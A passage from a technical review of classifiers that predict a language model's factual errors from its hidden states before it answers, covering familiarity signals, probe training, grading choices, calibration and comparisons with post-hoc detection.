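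KEEN's scores had correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 with question-answering accuracy across six models, and of 0.66 to 0.77 with FActScore on the two models tested. These correlations are substantial, but a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variance. The version trained on short questions also predicted FActScore, with a correlation of 0.62 for Vicuna-13B, which means much of what it had learned carried over to longer text.

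Popularity might explain these results, since models tend to answer better about famous entities. The number of visits to an entity's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, but a few very famous entities can dominate a correlation based on raw page views. Gottesman and Geva report a fairer comparison in a footnote, using the logarithm of page views. KEEN still did better in every case, but only by 0.66 to 0.65 for Vicuna-13B's biographies.

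They also tested whether an entity's KEEN score rises when the model learns more about it. They trained LLaMA-2-7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities, without changing the probe. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score rose by 0.18.

The same training made the model less accurate on other entities, but the KEEN score did not reflect the drop. Gottesman and Geva selected 85 entities for which accuracy had fallen, from 0.50 to 0.24 on average, while the KEEN score had barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.49. When they copied each subject's hidden states from an intermediate layer directly into the second-to-last layer, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original average. The information was still in the hidden states, but the later layers had stopped using it. KEEN measures what is available for recall, which can differ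 from what the model will write.

A score for an entity is also coarser than a prediction for a question. As Gottesman and Geva point out, KEEN might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but this doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended. KEEN also requires a named entity, which the rodeo question doesn't have.

### Features for known and unknown entities

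In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) altered a model's hidden states and observed the effect on its answers to test whether the model uses information about its own familiarity with an entity. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters and reproduced their findings on Llama 3.1 8B.

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild a hidden state $x$ from a few directions in a large dictionary:

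$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant vector. The activation $a_j(x)$ measures how much of that direction the hidden state contains, and it is zero for most directions. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent. Some latents correspond to recognizable properties of the text, whereas individual numbers in a hidden state seldom do.

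Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. For each latent, they compared how often it was active on the last token of the entity's name:

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

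Here $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown entities that activate latent $j$, and $f_j^{\text{known}}$ is the share of known ones. A score near 1 means the latent activates almost only on unknown entities. Swapping the two terms gives the score for known entities. A latent's lowest score across the four types of entity measures how general it is. The highest-scoring latents on this measure were in the middle layers. One activated on the known entities "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the unknown entities "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

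To test for a causal effect, they added a multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden states, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_j$, while the model processed questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals, and preventing the model from writing the "unknown" direction into its hidden states reduced them a lot. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but made up an answer when the "known" direction was added.

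The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, which is a large intervention, and the effects were weaker in the two bigger models. Still, the experiment shows that these directions can influence whether a model answers. The researchers had found the directions in the base model, before any chat training, which suggests that training a model to refuse uses a familiarity signal it already has.

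The signal also affects recall. The attention heads that extract attributes attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known entity's representation reduced that attention, and adding the "known" direction increased it. Familiarity therefore seems to help control how much information about the subject reaches the last token.

A model can recognize an entity and still answer a question about it incorrectly. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for latents that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, using questions that the older Gemma 2B chat model hadn't refused. They read the hidden state just before the answer, at the marker that opens the model's turn. Their best latent reached an AUROC of 0.732, so it predicts errors better than chance but misses many of them. On ordinary text, the same latent responded to passages about missing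 information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and correctness on the same entities. The study asked four Polish Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, and about similar sets of cities, writers and musicians. Before the first answer token, a linear probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. Yet the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five of its sampled answers, and the largest did so for 19. With a more lenient grader, the counts rose to 6 and 33.

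The smallest model's hidden states thus marked athletes as familiar even when the model could answer few questions about them reliably. Separating right answers from wrong ones was much harder among the famous athletes. A probe on the largest model reached 0.93, but results were inconsistent across models and grading thresholds, and Brzezinka calls the figure "suggestive rather than established". The models also made almost no use of the familiarity signal when answering. Across 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, most of whom were obscure or invented, they refused twice and hedged once.

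### Training on familiarity alone

If pre-hoc classifiers rely largely on familiarity, it should be possible to train one without labels showing which answers were right. Li and colleagues did this for HALLUCANA, their system for reducing errors while a model generates text. They trained small classifiers on the hidden states of Falcon-7B-instruct, using two kinds of label and questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

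The accuracy label is 1 if the model's greedy answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The familiarity label comes from the text on which the model trained, which is publicly available for Falcon. Li and colleagues ran a program over this text to identify names, dates and similar items, and counted how often each set of three appeared consecutively. A triple such as Barack Obama, US president and 2008 points to a particular event, his election, whereas a pair such as France and Argentina could come from almost any context. They then built triples from each training question and its reference answer, and took the geometric mean of their counts:

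$$\text{familiarity} = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$$

Each $c$ is the count for one of the question's $k$ triples. The classifier is trained to predict this familiarity value, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is computed without using the model's answer. The value only weakly predicted whether answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.624 on TriviaQA and 0.647 on Natural Questions.

The test was quite different from the training questions. Falcon wrote biographies of 183 people, and the classifiers had to rank them by FActScore. To score a ranking, Li and colleagues discarded the biographies one at a time, starting with those predicted to be least factual, and plotted the average FActScore of the rest. They compared the area under this curve, $A$, with the areas for a random ranking and a perfect one:

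$$100 \times \frac{A - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The classifier trained on familiarity scored 48.1 and the one trained on accuracy scored 44.2, both reading only the last prompt token. SelfCheckGPT, a post-hoc method that compares the finished text with several extra samples, scored 52.6. The two pre-hoc classifiers' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.63, even though the familiarity classifier was never trained on accuracy labels. A classifier trained on accuracy therefore seems to learn largely to recognize familiar contexts.

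During generation, the order reversed. Classifiers that read the end of each sentence scored 37.5 when trained on accuracy and 23.1 when trained on familiarity. A plausible explanation is that, before any text exists, familiarity with the context is one of the best available guides to whether the answer will be true, but it is less useful for judging a particular sentence once the model has written it. "Obama was born in Honolulu" and "Obama was born in Chicago" both pair a famous person with a city closely linked to him, but only the first is true.

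The training data also differed, so the reversal doesn't clearly support this explanation. The mid-generation classifier for familiarity was trained only on sentences containing the reference answer, so its training data included no false ones. The classifier it was compared with was trained on the model's own answers, both right and wrong. This difference alone could explain part of the gap. The scores before generation measure predictions about whole biographies, while those during generation measure predictions about single sentences, so the two aren't directly comparable. A lead of 3.9 points on 183 biographies from one model is too small to show that familiarity labels are better for pre-hoc prediction, but it does show that a classifier can do about as well without accuracy labels.

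### Errors that look like recall

A classifier that relies on familiarity should have trouble detecting errors about familiar things. Building on this problem, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether its output is true.

Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. (Obama actually taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the example works if "studied" is replaced with "taught".) The model may use the same association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong because he was born in Honolulu.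 In both cases the model is recalling a real connection. By contrast, a model might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" despite having learned nothing about her.

To sort errors into these two kinds, Cheang and colleagues tested how much each wrong answer depended on the subject. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts that asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and recorded the greedy answers. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and compared the model's output probabilities with and without the block. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

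$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}$$

$P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the block, and $M(t)$ is their average. The divergence is 0 if the block leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as they differ more.

The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated hallucinations, because they depended heavily on the subject, and the rest counted as unassociated hallucinations. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Even some correct answers fall below this cut-off, so the unassociated group probably includes wrong answers that depended somewhat on the subject.

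Attention to the subject was similar for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but attention blocking defined the groups, so other measurements are more informative. Corrupting the hidden states of the subject or of the last token affected these two groups similarly and had much less effect on unassociated hallucinations. The researchers also compared the last token's hidden states within each group at layer 25, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 among unassociated ones. When little information about the subject reaches the last token, the shared wording of the prompts makes the hidden states look alike.

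Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. Each used 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers for training and 200 of each for testing, with results averaged over five random splits. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Detector | What it reads | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hidden states of the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
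| Attention | Attention from the last prompt token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Last token | Hidden state of the last prompt token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability | Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity | Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The paper presents these as hallucination detectors, but the top three use only positions within the prompt. That makes them pre-hoc classifiers, so the objection applies to them directly. Page views and answer probability scored 0.48 and 0.49, which is about the same as guessing. The detectors that use the model's internal states scored between 0.58 and 0.69 on associated hallucinations, which is poor but better than chance. Mistral's results showed the same pattern.

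Checking for hallucinations after the model answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Cheang and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and used the agreement between them to detect hallucinations. For LLaMA, this method had an AUROC of 0.84 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 on associated ones. A strong but misleading association tends to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

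Training LLaMA to refuse showed the same difference. After training on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged, the model refused 82% of new prompts of the unassociated kind. It also refused 28% of new prompts that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it hardly distinguished between these two groups. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

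### What the objection leaves standing

These results are a good reason not to call a pre-hoc classifier a truth detector. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for why such a detector might not exist. Refusing is the model's own decision, so the hidden states that produce a refusal must encode it somehow. But correctness depends on whether the output matches the world, and a model can generate text without representing that match. In the paper's experiments, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most over the best predictor based on the prompt.

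But a sign of familiarity can predict errors even if the hidden state doesn't represent truth. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated hallucinations, which detectors found easily. The signal for associated hallucinations is harder to interpret. The best detector's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.72, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the detector may have learned a fact about the questions, that some of the four relations are harder than others.

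A good overall score can conceal the weakness. When a test mixes two kinds of error, a classifier's AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on each kind, weighted by how common they are. Suppose one classifier matched the best results in the table, 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 on associated ones. With LLaMA's mix of errors, its overall AUROC would be

$$0.84 \times 0.93 + 0.16 \times 0.69 \approx 0.89$$

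If the proportions were reversed, the same classifier would score about 0.73.

The proportions change with how well known the person is. Among the least popular people, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and only 1% were associated ones. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up 29% of the errors. If users mostly ask about well-known people, a pre-hoc classifier will miss a larger share of errors in practice than a test full of obscure names would suggest. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting detection results separately for the two kinds of error. They tested only short completions about people, using two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the proportions for other subjects and longer answers are unknown.

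## How to train a classifier on a frozen model

What a probe learns depends on its training examples. Each example pairs a hidden state from a prompt with a label for whether the model's answer was wrong. If most of the wrong answers concern obscure people, the probe may learn little more than to recognize obscurity. Most of the work in building a pre-hoc classifier therefore goes into collecting questions and grading answers, while fitting the probe may take only seconds.

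### Collecting questions and answers

The training set needs many questions that the model answers correctly and many that it answers incorrectly, because a probe can't learn to separate two groups if one is nearly empty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose question sets of moderate difficulty for this reason. They also avoided multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly by guessing. Wang and colleagues excluded such questions too, because a reply that discusses several options may contain the correct one even if the model chooses another.

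If the same question is in both the training and test data, the probe can memorize its label in training and reuse it in the test. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and questions with very short answers from PopQA, a set of template-based questions about named entities, which reduced it from 14,267 questions to 11,360. They then randomly assigned 20% of the questions to a training set for fitting the probe, 10% to a validation set for choosing its settings, and 70% to the final test.

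Next, the model answers every question, ideally with the prompt format and decoding settings it will use in practice. The format affects both the hidden states and the answers, and the temperature affects how often the answers are wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues put three solved examples in each prompt so that the model would answer in a form their grading program could read.

### Grading the answers

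Under the strictest grading rule, exact match, a reply counts as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. Alnuhait and colleagues labelled their training data this way, but they point out that the rule gives no credit for partly correct answers. If the reference is "May 2024", the replies "May" and "2025" are both labelled incorrect, even though "May" is partly right.

Substring matching accepts any reply that contains the reference answer. It rejects a correct paraphrase, such as "Holland" when the reference is "the Netherlands", and it can accept a wrong reply, such as "It isn't in Idaho" when the reference is "Idaho". Short answers are especially risky because they can appear inside unrelated words, as "Ali" does in "Australia". Wang and colleagues therefore dropped questions whose reference answers had three characters or fewer.

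To avoid rejecting correct paraphrases, Miftakhova and Zaytsev accepted a reply if it either contained the reference answer or passed two similarity tests. The first, ROUGE-L, measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The second uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Looser rules like these accept some correct answers that stricter rules would reject, but they can also accept a wrong answer with nearly the right wording, such as a full sentence with one wrong date.

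Random grading mistakes mostly add noise, but systematic ones can bias the probe. For example, if a matching rule often rejects correct Russian names because they have several English spellings, the probe may learn that the model is more likely to be wrong about Russians. A test graded by the same rule won't expose this error, because it rejects the same names.

Anyone training a probe has to decide how to label refusals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as wrong, and found that their probes gave these questions lower scores than questions the model had tried to answer and got wrong. Refusals are therefore easy to classify, and including them can raise a probe's AUROC without improving its ability to predict false statements. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding refusals when they searched for a signal of correctness. Another option is to give refusals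 a separate label and report results with and without them.

### Why the model stays frozen

When the model's weights stay fixed, the probe can only use information that is already in the hidden states, although a large probe may do some further computation. If researchers instead fine-tune the model to predict its own errors, its success may come from something it learned during that training.

Freezing the model also keeps the labels valid. Fine-tuning can change the model's answers, and the labels would then describe the old ones. Developers could avoid this by fine-tuning a copy and using the original to answer, but they would have to run a second full-sized model on every question.

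Training a probe takes much less computation than fine-tuning the language model. Wang and colleagues timed several methods on LLaMA-2-7B with 2,272 training questions from PopQA. Extracting the hidden states, which they had to do only once, took 72 seconds. Each pass through the training data then took 0.012 seconds on one GPU. Fine-tuning the whole model took 185 seconds per pass on four GPUs, and training small add-on weights took 117 seconds per pass on one GPU.

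The probe on the middle layer takes less compute to train than full fine-tuning, and it had a higher AUROC in 10 of 12 cases across four models and three question sets. However, the smallest question set provided only about 250 training questions, so the fine-tuned models may have overfitted, and more data might change the result.

A probe trained on a frozen model may stop working when the developer updates the model. The new version may get different questions right, so some labels will be out of date. Its hidden states will also have changed, and the probe may not fit them. After an update, developers need to grade at least enough new answers to check that the probe still works.

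A probe trained on one model usually fails on an entirely different one. Alnuhait and colleagues applied a probe for Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B and got an accuracy of 48.4%, which is no better than guessing. The accuracy was the same however much of the text the probe was given, which suggests that the probe gave almost every question the same label.

Wang and colleagues developed a way to adapt a probe to a new model without generating or grading that model's answers. They run the same questions through the old and new models and train the probe to predict the old model's labels, while also training its early layers to extract features with similar distributions from both models. The method assumes that a given set of features indicates the same risk of a false answer in either model. If the new model has learned a fact that the old one lacked, the labels won't reflect it.

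### Choosing a layer and a token

A single pass over the prompt yields the hidden states of every layer. At the last prompt token of LLaMA-2-7B, these are 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. At two bytes per number, 10,000 questions take up about 2.6 gigabytes. An easy mistake is to use the last token's hidden states after the model has answered. Those states reflect the answer, so a probe trained on them is a post-hoc classifier.

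Choosing which layer to probe requires separate data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions for this. They tried every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. For each layer, they fitted the probe on two-thirds of the questions and scored it on the rest. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

A layer chosen on trivia may not be the best for other questions. On simple arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter model's probe had an AUROC of 0.835 at layer 76, but would have had 0.979 at layer 32. Reporting the higher figure would tend to overstate the probe's performance, because the layer would have been chosen for its score on the test questions.

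This effect can be large when the test set is small. Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 156 questions. Chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{156}} \approx 0.037$$

The highest of 32 independent measurements is, on average, about two standard errors above the true value, so the "best" layer would appear to be nearly 78% accurate. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers make similar mistakes. Alnuhait and colleagues used 156 test questions for mathematics. They write in their main text that they chose the layer on validation data, but in an appendix they describe calculating test accuracy for every layer and every way of combining tokens. Their reported accuracies may therefore be somewhat too high.

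Researchers also disagree about which tokens to use. Wang and colleagues compared the last prompt token with an average over all the question's tokens. At the final layer, the two were within 2 AUROC points of each other on template-based questions, but the last token was 3 to 8 points better on real search queries. In a smaller comparison on one layer of Llama 3 8B, Alnuhait and colleagues found that averaging was more accurate, at 75.9%, compared with 71.0% for the last token and 70.5% for taking the maximum of each number across tokens.

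A probe that reads only the last token may be more fragile than one that averages over tokens. When Alnuhait and colleagues removed the final three tokens of the input, the last-token probe's accuracy fell to 51.3%, but the averaging probe's fell only to 71.6%. A last-token probe depends on reading the right position, so a small change to the end of the prompt could make it fail.

A classifier can also combine several layers, but there is little evidence on whether this helps. Wang and colleagues tested the middle layer and each of the last two layers separately. For LLaMA-2-7B on PopQA, the three AUROCs were within 0.1 points of one another, and the largest gap for any model and question set was 4.2 points. Concatenating all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B would give a linear probe 131,073 parameters and make it easier to overfit. Gottesman and Geva's KEEN avoids this by averaging three neighbouring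 layers. With one middle layer, the system can make its prediction halfway through the network and skip the remaining layers if it won't answer.

### The difference-of-means probe

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use one of the simplest possible probes. They average the hidden states of the questions the model answered correctly, do the same for those it answered incorrectly, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect}}$$

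The two averages $\mu$ are called centroids, and $w$ points from the incorrect one to the correct one. The score of a new hidden state $h$ is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint $m$ between the centroids:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - m)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad m = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} + \mu_{\text{incorrect}}}{2}$$

Here $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of $w$. Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, and that the centroids were (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, −1) for incorrect ones. Then $w$ is (2, 2), its length is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, and the midpoint is (2, 0). A new state (3, 0) differs from the midpoint by (1, 0), so its score is

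$$\frac{1 \times 2 + 0 \times 2}{2.83} \approx 0.71$$

A higher score means a lower risk of error. The correct and incorrect centroids have scores of 1.41 and −1.41, so the new state is on the correct side, with a score halfway between those of the midpoint and the correct centroid.

The score of 0.71 does not mean a 71% chance of a correct answer. It is a distance, which can be negative or greater than 1. The probability that goes with it depends on how widely the hidden states scatter around their centroids. Suppose that correct and incorrect answers are equally common, and that each group forms a round, bell-shaped cloud with variance $s^2$ in every direction. Then

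$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w \rVert \cdot \text{score}(h)}{s^2}\right)$$

In the example, $\lVert w \rVert$ times the score is 2. With a variance of 1, the probability of a correct answer is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. With a variance of 4, it is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62. The probability also depends on how often the model is right overall. If only one answer in ten is correct, the probability at a variance of 1 falls from 0.88 to 0.45, although the score is still 0.71.

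Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and this variation adds noise to the score wherever it overlaps with $w$. Logistic regression, which fits a linear probe by adjusting its weights to reduce prediction errors, can give such directions less weight. But it has to estimate thousands of weights together, whereas the difference of means needs only two averages. In tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, 160 questions were enough to train a usable probe, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on all 48,540.

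### Linear probes and small neural networks

FacLens, the classifier from Wang and colleagues, passes the hidden state through three layers of 256 units before a final linear layer. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 1.2 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. FactCheckmate, from Alnuhait and colleagues, uses a network with two layers. Neither group tested a linear probe on the same hidden states and labels, so it isn't clear that their classifiers need the extra layers.

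Some indirect evidence favours simple classifiers when the topic of the questions may change. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained two classifiers on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from a question's wording. One was a logistic regression and the other a large set of decision trees, which can fit much more complicated patterns. For Llama 3.1 8B, the trees did better on trivia (AUROC 0.896 compared with 0.852) but worse on the birth years of notable people (0.560 compared with 0.630), a topic that neither classifier had trained on. The same reversal occurred for all six models. Hidden states may behave differently from text embeddings, but a more flexible probe trained on them could also learn patterns that hold only for its training questions.

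### Calibrating and testing

Calibration converts a score into a probability. A common method fits a curve with two parameters, $a$ and $b$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a \cdot \text{score} + b)$$

The curve should be fitted to questions the probe hasn't seen. A probe separates its training questions unusually well, so a curve fitted to them would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

Classifiers that already output a number between 0 and 1 may need calibration too. Alnuhait and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so its outputs fit a model that is wrong half the time. Suppose such a classifier predicts a 0.60 risk of error for an answer from a model that is wrong 72.2% of the time, as in Wang and colleagues' data. The predicted odds of an error are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Multiplying these by the model's overall odds of an error, 0.722 / 0.278 ≈ 2.6, gives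 3.9, or a corrected risk of about 0.80.

Calibration on one kind of question may not hold for another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used their probes to sort questions into "correct" and "incorrect", using a threshold chosen on trivia questions. For Ministral 8B, the probe ranked questions about the locations of cities well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but it sorted only 50.0% of them correctly. A probe and threshold fitted to city questions sorted 77.4% correctly. If all the scores for a new kind of question shift in the same direction, their order stays the same, but most may fall on one side of the old threshold.

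The final test should use questions that played no part in fitting the probe, choosing its layer or calibrating it, and some should differ in kind from the training questions. The probe isn't worth training if it can't beat simple baselines. In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's tests, predicting errors from input length gave AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60, and asking the model whether it could respond correctly gave 0.48 to 0.61.

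### Soft targets and learned token weights

In June 2026, Miftakhova and Zaytsev proposed soft-target attention probing, which changes two steps of this procedure, the labels and the choice of tokens.

A standard label comes from one greedy answer and is either 0 or 1. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sample ten answers to each training question at a temperature of 1 and use the share that are wrong as the label. This soft target estimates the prompt's hallucination risk, and they prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same ten grades has a lower variance. The label is still noisy. For a question with a true risk of 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.16, compared with 0.5 for a label from one sampled answer.

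The probe learns by minimizing the cross-entropy between its prediction $\hat{p}$ and the soft target $\hat{y}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\hat{y}\log\hat{p} + (1-\hat{y})\log(1-\hat{p})\right]$$

This loss is linear in the label $\hat{y}$, so a label of 0.7 has the same effect as ten copies of the question, seven labelled wrong and three labelled right. Soft targets therefore work much like Kadavath and colleagues' labels for P(IK), but Miftakhova and Zaytsev keep the model frozen.

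The second change lets the probe learn which prompt tokens matter. A query vector $q$, which is the same for every prompt, determines a weight $\alpha_j$ for each token's hidden state $h_j$, and the probe reads the weighted average:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot h_k)}, \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot \hat{h} + b)$$

If a prompt had three tokens with values of $q \cdot h_j$ equal to 2, 0 and 0, their weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Training adjusts $q$ along with $w$ and $b$, so a probe on LLaMA-2-7B has 8,193 trainable parameters. The learned weights can concentrate on the last token, spread evenly across all tokens or fall somewhere in between, so the researcher doesn't have to choose in advance.

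The main experiments used five models with up to 9 billion parameters: three Qwen models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-4-E2B. The questions came from Natural Questions, the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Every prompt included a passage and told the model to answer from it. The probes therefore predicted when a model would misread the passage at least as much as when it would fail to recall a fact, so the results may not apply to questions without a passage.

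Averaged over the five models, the AUROCs were:

| Question set | Linear probe, 0/1 labels | Attention probe, 0/1 labels | Attention probe, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.629 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.729 |
| HotpotQA | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.650 |

Most of the improvement comes from the attention probe, which added about 0.086 on average, while soft targets added another 0.027. However, the linear probe was a weak baseline because it read an unweighted average of the last layer's hidden states, which did worse than the last token on search queries in tests by Wang and colleagues. A linear probe on the last prompt token would have been a fairer comparison. The experiments also didn't include a linear probe trained on soft targets, so they don't show whether soft targets help without attention.

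The gain from soft targets ranged from 0 to 0.081 across the 15 combinations of model and question set, and was statistically significant in a test based on the methods' ranks. In two of the HotpotQA combinations, the results with and without soft targets are identical to four digits. Separately trained probes would rarely match so closely, so these entries may contain an error.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev also compared the plain error rate with five other soft targets. On SQuAD, the error rate gave an average AUROC of 0.795. Weighting each answer by its probability gave 0.778, and measuring how much the sampled answers differed in meaning from the reference answer gave 0.547. Similarity is a poor substitute for grading because a wrong date can be very close in meaning to the right one.

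More samples per question also helped. With Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, AUROC rose from 0.525 with three samples to 0.538 with five and 0.583 with ten. With Llama-2-7B, it rose from 0.575 to 0.591. In the main experiment, however, AUROC was 0.655 for the same model, question set and number of samples, and even the probe with 0/1 labels scored 0.601. The two experiments evidently differed in some way, so the trend is more informative than the individual values.

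In a comparison of attention probes trained at five depths, the best depth varied with the model and question set, but intermediate layers were consistently among the best.

Sampling ten answers to each of SQuAD's 8,456 training questions requires generating and grading 84,560 answers per model. The full SQuAD collection has more than 100,000 questions, so similar effort could have produced one answer to each of 84,560 different questions. The error bound that Miftakhova and Zaytsev derive suggests this would work at least as well. One part of the bound depends on the total number of sampled answers, which is the same either way, and the other typically shrinks as the number of questions grows. Soft targets therefore make most sense when questions with reference answers are scarce. Miftakhova and Zaytsev didn't test this trade-off, because their experiments varied the number of samples per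 question without holding the total number of answers fixed.

The method can also fail badly. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, soft targets lowered the attention probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.744 to 0.570. For Qwen2.5-3B, the plain linear probe reached 0.639, but the attention probe with 0/1 labels scored exactly 0.500, which suggests that it learned nothing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the attention probe beat the linear one for all four models, by 0.02 to 0.22. This contradicts Miftakhova and Zaytsev's own conclusion that attention offers no advantage when the answer is a single token.

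## Accuracy before generation compared with accuracy after it

The best post-hoc classifier is at least as accurate as the best pre-hoc one. Measuring how much accuracy is lost in practice by judging before generation requires two classifiers for the same model and questions, one that reads only the prompt and one that also reads the answer. In such tests on short answers, the loss is usually modest, but several of the post-hoc classifiers were handicapped, which made the loss look smaller than it is.

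### Adding the answer to the question

Alnuhait and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, in the version of FactCheckmate published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. Their classifier averages the hidden states of all its input tokens at one layer and passes the average through a small network. They trained one classifier on the question alone and another on the question and the model's answer.

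The metric is accuracy, and guessing should score about 50% because the training data had about as many right answers as wrong ones. All the models shared one set of test questions, so the balance of right and wrong answers in the test could differ between models. The classifiers that failed to transfer between models apparently gave nearly every question the same label. They scored between 48% and 52%, so right and wrong answers must have been about equally common in their test data.

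On Natural Questions, the classifier for Llama2-7B scored 71.8% from the question alone and 72.8% with the answer. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 74.5% and 83.3%. Averaging the published scores over all fifteen models in the main comparison gives:

| Question set | Test questions | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 73.9% | 77.0% |
| Medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) | 300 | 75.9% | 78.5% |
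| Science exams (MMLU) | 276 | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 156 | 72.5% | 72.4% |

On Natural Questions, adding the answer raised accuracy for every model, by 0.8 to 8.8 points. If two classifiers disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The one-point gap for Llama2-7B could therefore be due to chance, but the gap for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is too large for that. On mathematics, adding the answer did not improve accuracy, though 156 questions are too few to detect a small improvement.

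Averaging over tokens probably understates how much the answer helps. If a question has twelve tokens and its answer has three, the answer contributes only a fifth of the average. When Alnuhait and colleagues compared averaging with using the last token on Llama 3 8B, adding the answer raised accuracy from 75.9% to 79.4% with averaging, but from 71.0% to 81.7% with the last token. The gap between the best pre-hoc and best post-hoc scores was 5.8 points, compared with 3.5 under averaging alone. They used averaging throughout the main comparison because it worked best on the question alone, a choice that favours pre-hoc prediction.

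### The high scores on MMLU

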